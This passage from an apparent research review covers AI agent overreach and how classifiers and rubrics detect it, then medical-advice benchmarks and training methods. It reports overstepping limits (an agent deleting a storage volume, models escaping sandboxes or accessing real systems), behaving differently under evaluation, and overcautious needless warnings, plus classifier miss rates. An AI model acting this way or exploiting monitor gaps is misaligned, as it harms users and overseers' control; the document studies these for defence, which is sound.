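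Hidden states may not be essential either. When Jiao and Anderson fully retrained the same small model on the same transcripts and had it output its answer in words, it scored about 84, two points below TACIT. Much of TACIT's lead over the released guards therefore seems to come from training on relevant examples. Reading hidden states still takes much less compute. The simplest version of the detector has 5,121 adjustable numbers, roughly a millionth as many as the full model.

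### Checking actions against the user's request

Anthropic has deployed a detector for agent actions that the user hasn't permitted. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval before running commands or changing files, and users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative in which a language model classifier makes the decision. The classifier mainly targets overeager actions, where the agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve, and honest mistakes about what an action will affect. PocketOS's agent appears to have done both, though it ran in Cursor, without auto mode.

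The classifier works in stages:

1. Routine actions with little potential for damage, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check.
2. For anything riskier, the classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the quick check objects, the classifier considers the action again, this time reasoning in writing, and makes the final decision.
4. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

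The classifier compares what the user has written with what the agent is about to do. It does not read the agent's explanations, so a mistaken but persuasive justification cannot affect its decision. It treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorized until the user authorizes it, even if the action would serve the user's goal. A request to "clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting them in bulk, and "can we fix this?" does not instruct the agent to make the fix.

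The target of an action matters as much as its type. In one example from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a shared computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user wanted a job cancelled, but this one could have belonged to somebody else.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases of overreach, which employees had either refused at the time or flagged later:

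| Stage | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The second check removes most of the false alarms but lets more overreach through. A rate of 0.4% is about 40 needless blocks in 10,000 actions, and a block usually requires only another attempt. The share of warnings that are correct also depends on how rare overreach is. The 17% is much less certain because it represents only about nine of the 52 cases, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also excludes overreach that no employee noticed.

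In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the existing version history. The user asked for a cleanup but didn't mention overwriting history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

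These misses suggest that permission needs a separate test, because a detector can predict exactly what an action will do and still be wrong about whether the user agreed to it. "Clean up" is like the open-textured words in legal rules, in that reasonable people could disagree about how much it covers. When the consequences are serious, asking the user settles the question better than interpreting the original words.

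More information can reduce other misjudgments, which come from missing facts. The research company Apollo Research tested auto mode with artificial attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the environment. For example, the classifier is told whether a code repository is public, which can determine whether sending code there is routine or a leak. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier now also receives a list of unsaved changes before the agent runs a command that could discard them.

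### Classifier and human reviewers

A detector that misses 17% of overreach sounds poor next to a careful person, but few people stay careful through hundreds of requests. Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. (Nothing dangerous ran if a tester approved it.)

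The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the auto mode classifier's rate stayed the same.

The published overlap also shows that adding an inattentive reviewer to the classifier would barely help. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Together they would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, and missed the other 110.

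The experiment doesn't show that the classifier judges permission better than an attentive owner would. The testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and the commands were clearly dangerous, so the experiment tested whether they could recognize harm. The 52 real cases are a closer test of judging permission. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of its requests to run individual commands, so they don't approve everything by reflex. A plan may be easier to judge because it shows what the commands are for.

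In real sessions from May and June 2026 that a safety system had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have done different work in each, and because a language model graded the harm. Users in the manual sessions could refuse individual actions, but a person who clicks "approve" without reading has formally authorized the action, and the click is almost no evidence of what they wanted.

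Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. At PocketOS, a person doing so would have seen the words "delete volume" before the nine-second deletion began.

### Whether newer models overstep less

A model that rarely exceeds its permission leaves less for a detector to catch. Results from November 2026 suggest progress. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that in controlled tests, Anthropic's new model, Mythos 5.2, was less likely to leave its sandbox, a closed-off environment for running programs.

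The UK AI Security Institute gave an earlier version, Mythos 5, a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and the usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In other incidents the models had been misinformed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The prompt was therefore wrong about the deciding fact, rather than just omitting it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe, so such incidents seem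 to be very rare.

Milder overreach still occurs. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) includes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal impact.

The improvement in the sandbox tests might be partly due to models recognizing a test and behaving better in it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Mythos 5.2, the safety report Anthropic published with the model. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, reviewers found signs in the model's internal states that it was treating the situation as a test, and linked those signs to a specific choice it made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, the card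 gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction.

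## How to test judgment about appropriateness

A detector can pass a matched pair, in which one deciding fact changes, without any judgment about the case. Suppose it reads a user's message and the reply "Take ibuprofen", and should warn when the advice is wrong for that user. The table compares two crude detectors on four messages:

| User's message | Correct verdict | Detector that reacts to any medicine | Detector that reacts to the word "warfarin" |
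|---|---|---|---|
| My knee hurts. | No warning | No warning | No warning |
| My knee hurts. I take warfarin. | Warning | Warning | Warning |
| My knee hurts. I take vitamin D. | No warning | Warning | No warning |
| My knee hurts. My father takes warfarin. | No warning | Warning | Warning |

Both detectors correctly classify the matched pair in the top two rows. The other rows are controls, where the extra detail makes no difference to the advice, and each detector fails at least one of them. Another useful control would keep the user's warfarin but change the reply to "Take paracetamol". This would expose a detector that reads only the user's message, as Basu and colleagues' probe for hazardous messages did.

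A detector that never warned would get three of these four rows right, so it is better to give credit only for getting all four right. If a test contained only bad advice, a detector that warned about everything would get full marks.

A test can penalize missed errors and needless warnings differently. In the earlier drug example, a patient who wrongly took the drug lost 5 units of health, and one who wrongly went without it missed a gain of 1. A test for that decision could deduct five points for a missed error and one for a needless warning. The choice of harmless cases also affects the result. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that a model can look well balanced on one set of harmless requests but refuse many requests in another.

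### Rewordings that should not matter

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a large test from control cases. They collected patients' questions and case descriptions, then had GPT-4o rewrite them in more colourful or more anxious language, or with the patient's gender swapped or removed. Physicians and five language models made three yes-or-no decisions about each version: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see a clinician in person, and whether they needed a test, scan or referral. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians who had read the original version. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

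On the original versions, GPT-4o matched the majority 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than the physicians (90.5%). Colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, had the lowest accuracy on the original versions, but its accuracy never fell by more than 3.6 points. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may be less affected by such changes.

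Some of these rewordings may have changed the case. Anxious language can be a symptom, and a patient's sex affects how likely some diseases are, although the team had removed cases containing words from a gender-specific list. They therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same after the rewording. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average, and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0.

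The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on these cases, but comparing the models with them is unfair because the team had selected cases on which the physicians' judgments were stable. The models' losses in accuracy are still informative, because the models changed their recommendations in response to details that had not changed the physicians' majority view.

Gourabathina and colleagues also scored harm (such as missing care a patient needed) separately from overburden (care a patient didn't need). Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewording often made this worse. On the self-care decision, Qwen2.5-32B had a lower overburden rate than several other models but much more harm under some rewordings, a difference that a single accuracy figure would not show.

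A model that sent every patient to a clinic would give the same answer to all these rewordings. Control cases are therefore useful only alongside cases where the answer should change, such as the linked medication cases that Hou and colleagues wrote.

### Graders who know the user

The person or model marking the answers also needs the deciding fact. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference this makes. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions about health and money. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a user with a particular profile. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice had written the profiles, which ranged from low to high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user might be chronically ill, in debt and isolated.

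For the most vulnerable users, the average rating fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the grader saw the profile. For the least vulnerable, it stayed the same or rose slightly, so a profile alone does not make the grader harsher. But nobody compared o3's ratings with experts' ratings, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

The models answered without access to the user profiles, so a low rating shows that the advice would be dangerous for that user, but not that the model failed to use information it had. To judge the model, a grader also needs to know which facts it was given and which it could have obtained with a question. Even without any information about the user, a model can still get a high rating from a grader who has seen the profile, for example by writing "Take ibuprofen unless you're on a blood thinner."

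In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts from the profile to the user's question. Ratings for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, about a point below what the grader gave without the profile. Ratings did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that users said they would be most likely to mention. For health questions, the two lists of five shared 4.5 facts on average. The users were ranking a ready-made list of 14 topics, which is easier than thinking of what to mention, so this overlap doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that patients leave out what matters.

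Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, applied the same rating scale to real conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. For 5,657 health conversations, the user had disclosed relevant health information in an earlier chat. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded each conversation with and without those earlier disclosures. About one in four conversations rated low-risk without the disclosures were rated high-risk with them, while only 5.6–9.9% of those rated high-risk became low-risk. Random variation in the grades would also change some ratings, but it would be unlikely to produce such a large difference between the two rates.

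The high-risk share rose most, by 26 to 30 percentage points, in conversations about fitness and lifestyle, which had looked like some of the safest. Fasting or lifting heavy weights is fine for most healthy adults, but can be dangerous for someone with an ulcer or recent surgery.

These ratings measure risk, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did not observe what happened to the users. It is also unclear how often ChatGPT had access to the earlier chats when it answered. Giving the grader a different user's disclosures would be a good further control. Any fall in the ratings would then come from something other than the facts about the original user.

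Even a grader with all the information may not apply the standard it is given. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) had 13 models label requests safe or unsafe under a written policy, then changed the policy. One new version classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. On requests in four languages, more than 15% of the labels should have changed under the new policies, but the models changed only about 5%.

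The models were more than twice as responsive when the team replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" but kept the same definitions. They could apparently follow the definitions but tended to fall back on the idea of "unsafe" they had learned in training. A narrower question, such as "Does this advice conflict with anything in the user's record?", might therefore work better than "Is this safe?" The grader should also have to pass a test on a set of matched pairs before anyone relies on it.

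### How HealthBench scores awareness of context

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, addresses the grading problem with rubrics, which are lists of criteria written in advance. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. A physician who has read the conversation can put the deciding fact into a criterion, so the grading model only has to check whether the answer meets it.

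Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. The score is the points an answer earns, including any deductions, divided by the total of the positive points available. A rubric for a user with a sore knee who mentions warfarin might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Warns against ibuprofen because of the warfarin | 8 |
| Suggests paracetamol | 5 |
| Asks about other medicines and conditions | 4 |
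| Explains when to see a doctor | 3 |
| Recommends ibuprofen | −9 |

An answer that gives the warning, suggests paracetamol and explains when to see a doctor scores 16 out of 20, or 0.8. One that recommends ibuprofen and explains when to see a doctor scores (3 − 9) ÷ 20, or −0.3.

HealthBench also assigns every criterion to one of five axes, including context awareness. In this example, the warning and the question about other medicines would probably belong to that axis. The first answer would earn 8 of their 12 points, for a context awareness score of 0.67. Each conversation also belongs to one of seven themes. The context seeking theme covers conversations where the user has left out something important and a good answer asks for it. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that models were still unreliable at context seeking even though the best models' average scores had doubled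 within a year.

A rubric covers only what its author thought of. If the first answer recommended ten times the normal dose of paracetamol, it would still score 0.8, because no criterion mentions the dose.

### Thirteen kinds of planted error

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested how often this happens. They had OpenAI's o3 answer questions from HealthBench and two similar benchmarks, then planted a single error in a copy of each answer:

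1. Two models decided which of 13 types of error could plausibly occur in the answer. A type went forward only if both agreed.
2. A third model made the smallest edit that would introduce the error.
3. A program checked the size of the edit, and another model checked that the error was present, read naturally and could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Edits that failed twice were dropped.
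4. A grading model scored the original and the altered answer separately, using the benchmark's own rubric.

In one example about a child's ear infection, the edit replaced acetaminophen or ibuprofen with aspirin. Many adults can take aspirin for pain, but in children it can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness, so the edit introduced a contextual error.

A tie was the most common result on all three benchmarks:

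| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered answer scored higher | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

(This AUROC compares each altered answer only with its own original, like the rank accuracy in Jiao and Anderson's tests of agents.)

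HealthBench Professional, which consists of clinicians' own queries, has about two criteria per question, compared with 11 for HealthBench. But more criteria don't guarantee a better test. Within HealthBench, questions with longer rubrics had fewer ties but no higher AUROC, because the extra criteria often favoured the altered answer. Changing the grading model didn't help much either. On a similar set of altered HealthBench answers, three graders from different companies scored between 0.61 and 0.66.

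The results for each type of error on HealthBench explain more. In this table, a relevant criterion is one written for that particular question that covers what the error changed:

| Planted error | Pairs | AUROC | Questions with no relevant criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little urgency | 55 | 0.846 | 24% |
| Treatment that contradicts the evidence | 233 | 0.774 | 45% |
| Missed contraindication | 44 | 0.761 | 47% |
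| Too much urgency | 103 | 0.675 | 47% |
| Omission of a critical step | 226 | 0.615 | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 118 | 0.593 | 41% |
| Overgeneralization | 211 | 0.552 | 64% |
| Wrong dose | 146 | 0.541 | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 73 | 0.541 | 79% |
| Unsupported additional diagnosis | 42 | 0.524 | 80% |
| Wrong numerical threshold | 228 | 0.518 | 88% |
| Fabricated evidence | 436 | 0.516 | 95% |
| Failure to seek information | 6 | 0.335 | 33% |

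A missed contraindication, such as recommending the acne drug isotretinoin to someone who is pregnant, is the clearest contextual error on the list. The rubrics detected it much better than wrong doses, wrong thresholds and fabricated evidence, which are purely factual errors. One would expect the reverse from a detector of false statements.

This is probably because a physician who reads that the patient is pregnant can anticipate dangerous drugs, but not every wrong number or invented study. Treatments that contradict the evidence are factual errors too, and the rubrics detected those about as well as contraindications. So whether a rubric detects an error seems to depend mainly on whether its author anticipated it.

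The contraindication result shouldn't be overstated, because it comes from 44 pairs and the altered answer scored lower in only 57% of them. On the other two benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.58 and 0.60. The error could be planted only in conversations that already contained the fact that ruled the treatment out.

Failure to seek information is the type that matters when nobody has stated the deciding fact, but there is almost no evidence about it. Only six pairs came from o3's answers, far too few to interpret. The edit deletes a request for information, and o3's answers may seldom have contained one. LiveMedBench provided 64 pairs, with an AUROC of 0.555, not clearly better than chance. When Farrow and colleagues wrote a criterion for this failure, the grader also found the failure in about 45% of the unaltered answers. Some of those answers may have needed a question, but the criterion couldn't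 separate them from the altered ones.

Some of the criteria for the other types of error worked better. The criterion for contraindications caught 57% of the planted errors and raised no false alarms on the 44 originals. The criterion for fabricated evidence caught 91%, but only because the grader flagged citations in general. When the researchers substituted real studies published after 2024, the grader labeled 29 of the 30 as fabricated.

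A fact checker that splits an answer into claims and searches the web for support caught about 78% of the planted errors in 380 pairs of original and altered answers that the rubrics had scored as ties. It isolated the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of the altered answers and flagged 87.5% of those claims as unsupported. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of these flags may have been correct. For contraindications, it caught 26 of 29 planted errors and flagged claims in 18 of the 29 originals. Developers are starting to use rubrics to train models as well as to test them, so errors that don't lower the score could also go uncorrected in training.

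### Who decides when experts disagree

Twelve clinical reviewers, including doctors, medical students and physiotherapists, checked 117 of the altered answers, with two reviewers per answer. They judged whether each error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on 69% of the answers.

That is less agreement than it sounds, because the reviewers answered "yes" about 80% of the time, and two people who did so at random would agree on 68% of the answers (0.8² + 0.2²). Most of the disagreement concerned four types of error: fabricated evidence, overconfidence, additional diagnoses and too much urgency. For the other nine types, agreement was 84%, compared with about 77% expected by chance.

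The reviewers agreed on all nine wrong doses and all nine wrong thresholds, most of which the rubrics missed. They also agreed on all nine cases of too little urgency, but on only four of the nine cases of too much. Needless caution is harder to penalize because experts don't agree on how much it matters.

The reviewers disagreed partly because the question was unclear. In one answer about hair transplants, the edit added an invented study to support a correct statistic. Both reviewers considered the study fake, but one thought it might persuade the patient to have the operation and the other thought the patient already had enough information to decide. A clearer question might have produced more agreement, but some disagreements are about medicine or values, and a test needs a way to handle them.

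Majority labels are the simplest solution. Gourabathina and colleagues used them, but these labels count a two-to-one split the same as a unanimous decision. If each physician's 90.5% accuracy was measured against a majority that included their own vote, then about 28% of the decisions were split. (A physician on a three-person panel averages 100% when all three agree and 67% when they don't.) On those decisions, a model is scored as wrong if its answer matches that of a qualified physician who was outvoted.

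Another approach is to accept a range of answers. This would have suited the study of breathing support, where either treatment was acceptable in several cases. But the range tends to widen as more experts join the panel. If each expert has a 5% chance of endorsing a bad option, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten will do so, so it makes sense to require support from a minimum share of the panel. Script concordance tests, which medical schools use to assess reasoning under uncertainty, deal with this by giving partial credit based on how many experts chose each answer.

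A contextual error is defined by what happens to people, so measured outcomes come closest to testing for it directly. But they are weak evidence about a single piece of advice. Suppose 1% of people on warfarin have a serious bleed, and 2% of those who also take ibuprofen do. Judged by outcomes alone, bad advice to add ibuprofen would look fine for 98 patients in 100. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 2,300 patients in each group. Outcomes are therefore better for comparing two systems across many patients, while expert judgment is more practical for marking individual answers. If experts still disagree about an answer, evaluators can report its result separately from the clear cases.

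### From test scores to real alarms

Half of the items in a set of matched pairs are wrong, but in ordinary use bad advice is probably much rarer. Suppose a detector catches 80% of contextual errors and wrongly flags 30% of good advice, and 2% of all advice is bad. Out of 10,000 pieces of advice:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice (200) | 160 | 40 |
| Good advice (9,800) | 2,940 | 6,860 |

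Only 160 of the 3,100 alarms, about 5%, are correct. On a test where half of the advice was bad, 73% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Its AUROC would be 0.75 in both settings, so AUROC does not reflect what share of the alarms are wrong.

Catching more errors would barely help. Even if the detector caught all 200, only 6% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate from 30% to 1% instead would raise that share to 62%. The web-search fact checker caught 78% of errors but also flagged 55% of original answers. If every flag on an original answer was a mistake, under 3% of its alarms would be correct.

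Whether an alarm that is right about 5% of the time is useful depends on what is done with the answers it flags. Blocking them all would withhold about 18 pieces of good advice for each bad one. In the earlier drug example, withholding treatment made sense only when the chance of harm was above one in six, and 5% is well below that.

Asking a question is less burdensome. If bad advice reduces a patient's health by 5 units, a question that settles the matter is worth about 0.26 units for a patient whose advice the detector flags (5.2% of 5), 0.03 for an unflagged patient and 0.1 for a patient picked at random. If the time and annoyance of answering amount to 0.15 units, the question is worth asking flagged patients but not everyone.

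## How to train judgment about appropriateness

Ordinary training can teach a model to ignore a user's circumstances. Suppose 1,000 users ask what to take for a sore knee, and ibuprofen is wrong for 50 of them (5%). One model recommends ibuprofen to everyone. Another correctly advises all 50 against it, but also wrongly advises 57 of the other 950 users (6%) against it. Training that counts all errors equally would favor the first model, which makes 50 errors to the second's 57.

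| | Always gives the general answer | Looks for exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Missed exceptions | 50 | 0 |
| False alarms | 0 | 57 |
| Correct answers | 95.0% | 94.3% |
| Cost, at 10 per missed exception and 1 per false alarm | 500 | 57 |

A reward for correct answers favours the first model. The ranking reverses if a missed exception does more than 1.14 times as much harm as a false alarm (57 ÷ 50). If it does ten times as much, the first model causes almost nine times as much harm as the second.

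Raising the penalty doesn't guarantee that a model will consider the details of the case, though. If the penalty for a missed exception is more than 19 times the penalty for a false alarm (950 ÷ 50), warning everyone scores better than warning no one, and neither policy uses any information about the user. Training on matched pairs removes both shortcuts, because a model that ignores the deciding fact gets half of the items wrong whichever answer it gives.

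A contextual error that a model makes consistently is hard to train away as well as hard to detect. A widely used training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all five sampled answers recommend ibuprofen to someone on warfarin, they get the same low score, so none is reinforced and the model has no better answer to learn from. Even if the model asks about other medicines in 1% of its answers, all five samples will omit the question about 95% of the time (0.99⁵).

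### Written principles and fixed rules

A developer can write down how a model should behave and train the model on that text. In Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic mostly favours values and judgment over strict rules, and explains the rules it keeps. The process is roughly this:

1. The developer writes the principles and the reasons for them.
2. It uses the text to create or score training examples. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes Anthropic's earlier method, in which automated feedback rewarded outputs that matched a shorter list of principles. According to The Decoder, Anthropic now uses the constitution to create synthetic training data.
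3. It trains the model on those examples and tests the resulting behaviour against the text.

Anthropic worries that a narrow rule can teach a model a broad bad habit. Its example is "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". A model that follows this rule even when it doesn't serve the user might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping people. Anthropic presents this as its current understanding, not as an experimental result.

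OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes hard rules that users can't override, defaults that they can, and rubrics for grey areas. One rubric for agents includes avoiding irreversible actions and keeping actions in proportion to the goal. OpenAI also points out that a model rarely knows the user's full situation, so explicit guidance is useful even for a capable model. A model can't take into account a fact that nobody has stated, and in that case a fixed rule such as "ask about other medicines first" works at least as well as judgment and is easier to predict.

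Rules suit irreversible actions particularly well. Suppose PocketOS's agent had been under a strict rule never to delete a storage volume until the user confirmed it by name. Anyone could have checked from the log whether the agent complied, without reconstructing its reasoning. The rule also wouldn't have required the agent to tell a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster from a one-in-10,000 chance, the kind of estimate that deletion depended on. Askell and colleagues accept much of this, and consider rules most useful when errors are very costly, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation.

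The usual objection to rules is that they can't list every fact that might decide a case. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient can combine in more than a million ways (2²⁰), and an exception may depend on several of them at once. PocketOS's agent had a rule against destructive git commands, but the rule didn't cover deleting a volume, which isn't a git command.

That reply is weaker against rules that name an action instead of a fact. "Ask before any deletion that you can't undo" works whether the volume holds customer data, evidence for a lawsuit or something nobody thought of. If the question costs €1 of someone's time and a wrong deletion costs €100,000, asking is worth it whenever the chance of a mistake is above one in 100,000. But applying the same rule to all health advice would fill every conversation with questions, so everyday advice still needs judgment about what to ask.

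The experimental evidence on written principles is thin, and some of it is discouraging. When Alloula and colleagues changed the written safety policy, the models judging requests mostly gave the same verdicts as before. They were also about as accurate with no policy in the prompt. Models that seem to follow a written policy may therefore be relying on earlier training that happens to agree with it. These tests only put the policy in the prompt, and training on a policy may work better. A direct test would train one copy of a model on rules alone and another on the same rules with reasons, then compare them on matched pairs that neither had seen.

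OpenAI acknowledges the further difficulty that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* is more sceptical and questions whether the constitution makes Claude's outputs safe or even predictable.

### Preference models that are told the context

Many chatbots learn from a preference model, also called a reward model, which scores answers according to what people are likely to prefer. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have compared. In the standard version, the probability that answer A beats answer B for prompt x is:

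P(A beats B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here r is the score and σ is the function that turns any number into a probability. If the people comparing the answers don't know whether the user takes warfarin, they have to assume something, and the model learns their assumption. Adding the context c to the input lets the scores differ between users:

P(A beats B | x, c) = σ(r(x, c, A) − r(x, c, B))

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, show that the error in comparing two answers has two sources. Write Δ for the true difference in value between the answers, Δ̂ for the model's estimate, and ĉ for the context the model assumes. Then:

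error ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

In the sore knee example, the first term is the error in comparing ibuprofen with paracetamol for someone known to take warfarin. The second is the damage from assuming the wrong medication list. Better training on stated facts can reduce the first term, but the second remains until somebody finds out about the warfarin.

To train the model on stated facts, the team built matched pairs in which the context reverses the preference:

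1. Take a prompt that leaves the purpose open, such as a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza.
2. Write two answers, one about nutrition and history and one about economics.
3. Write a scenario that favours each answer. In one, a student is writing for a nutrition class, and in the other, for a business competition.
4. Train the model to prefer the answer that fits the scenario.

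GPT-4 Turbo generated more than 20,000 such examples. The table shows how often each model chose the right answer on examples with new prompts:

| Model | Without the scenario | With the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B reward model, before this training | 51.0% | 74.9% |
| The same model, after this training | 51.1% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0% | 74.8% |

The middle column stays near 50% because the prompt alone doesn't determine the answer. The trained model had an advantage because its training examples came from the same source as the test. On another team's data, its accuracy rose less, from 67.9% to 78.7%. It also failed when the context called for deliberately bad answers, still preferring the ordinarily better answer in 52% of comparisons on one set of conversations.

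A newer experiment raises a more serious objection. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied preference models that receive a user's past choices as context. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on those choices, so the record described a user with the opposite tastes. On average, 86% of the models' originally correct predictions stayed the same.

Some answers are better for almost everyone, so not every prediction should have changed. But the models did use the record, since it raised Qwen's training accuracy on one dataset from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts such as the topics of earlier questions. A model could use a medical record in the same way, learning to advise caution when a record is long without connecting the advice to any particular drug.

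One remedy changes a small part of the model for each user. For each of that user's past comparisons, it adds an association between the chosen answer and high reward and subtracts the association between the rejected answer and high reward, so swapping the chosen and rejected answers reverses the update. This raised accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over the best alternatives.

It may also help to separate what people want from what the situation makes important. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a robot working near a stove. When the stove gets hot, the robot's owner has the same preference for safety over speed, but distance from the stove matters more. Modelling the two separately achieved the same accuracy with a tenth as many comparisons from simulated users. Similarly, taking warfarin doesn't change how much a patient wants to avoid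 a severe bleed, only how much the choice of painkiller affects that risk.

### Rubric scores as rewards

A rubric can reward a model for finding out the facts as well as for its final answer. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, trained Qwen2.5-7B in this way:

1. A language model removed or blurred important details in an exam question and listed what was missing. For a patient with chest pain, the list might include age, diabetes and how suddenly the pain began.
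2. The model in training could ask for details or answer.
3. A larger model played the user, revealed only what the trained model asked about, and assigned the rewards.

| Behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers when it should still be asking | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the missing details | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | 1.0 |
| Final answer is correct | 1.0 |
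| Final answer is wrong | −1.0 |
| Still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

On 400 test questions with missing details, the model's accuracy rose from 33% to 62%. It obtained every missing detail before answering 68% of the time, up from 21%. Its score on a sample of 500 HealthBench conversations rose from 0.526 to 0.606.

Better questions probably explain only part of the gain in accuracy. On medical exam questions with nothing missing, accuracy rose from 65% to 94%, so the model had also become much better at answering. The model also obtained more details, which is stronger evidence that it had learned to ask. Even that increase may be somewhat inflated, because the same judge model gave the rewards and graded the test, and the trained model could have adapted to how that judge scores.

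As a side effect of the training, the model answered directly on only 62.5% of a separate set of tasks that were already clear, whereas the original model always did. The published rates for these tasks are all consistent with a set of just eight, in which case the drop would be three tasks. Some drop is unsurprising because every training question was missing something, so the model had little reason to learn when asking for clarification was unnecessary.

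Rubric rewards, like rubrics in general, also don't penalize errors that no criterion covers. Here the list contained exactly the facts the developers had removed, but for a real patient, someone would have to work out which unstated facts matter.

### Matched cases and the price of a question

Matched cases can teach a model when to ask as well as what to recommend. For the sore knee, a training set needs at least three versions of the same message:

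| What the user adds | Response to reward |
|---|---|
| "I have no other conditions and take no medicines." | Recommend ibuprofen |
| "I take warfarin." | Suggest paracetamol |
| Nothing | Ask about medicines and conditions, or state the exceptions |

A model that gives the same response to all three versions gets two wrong. The third is the hardest to reward because the developer has to decide how much to penalize the model for asking a question.

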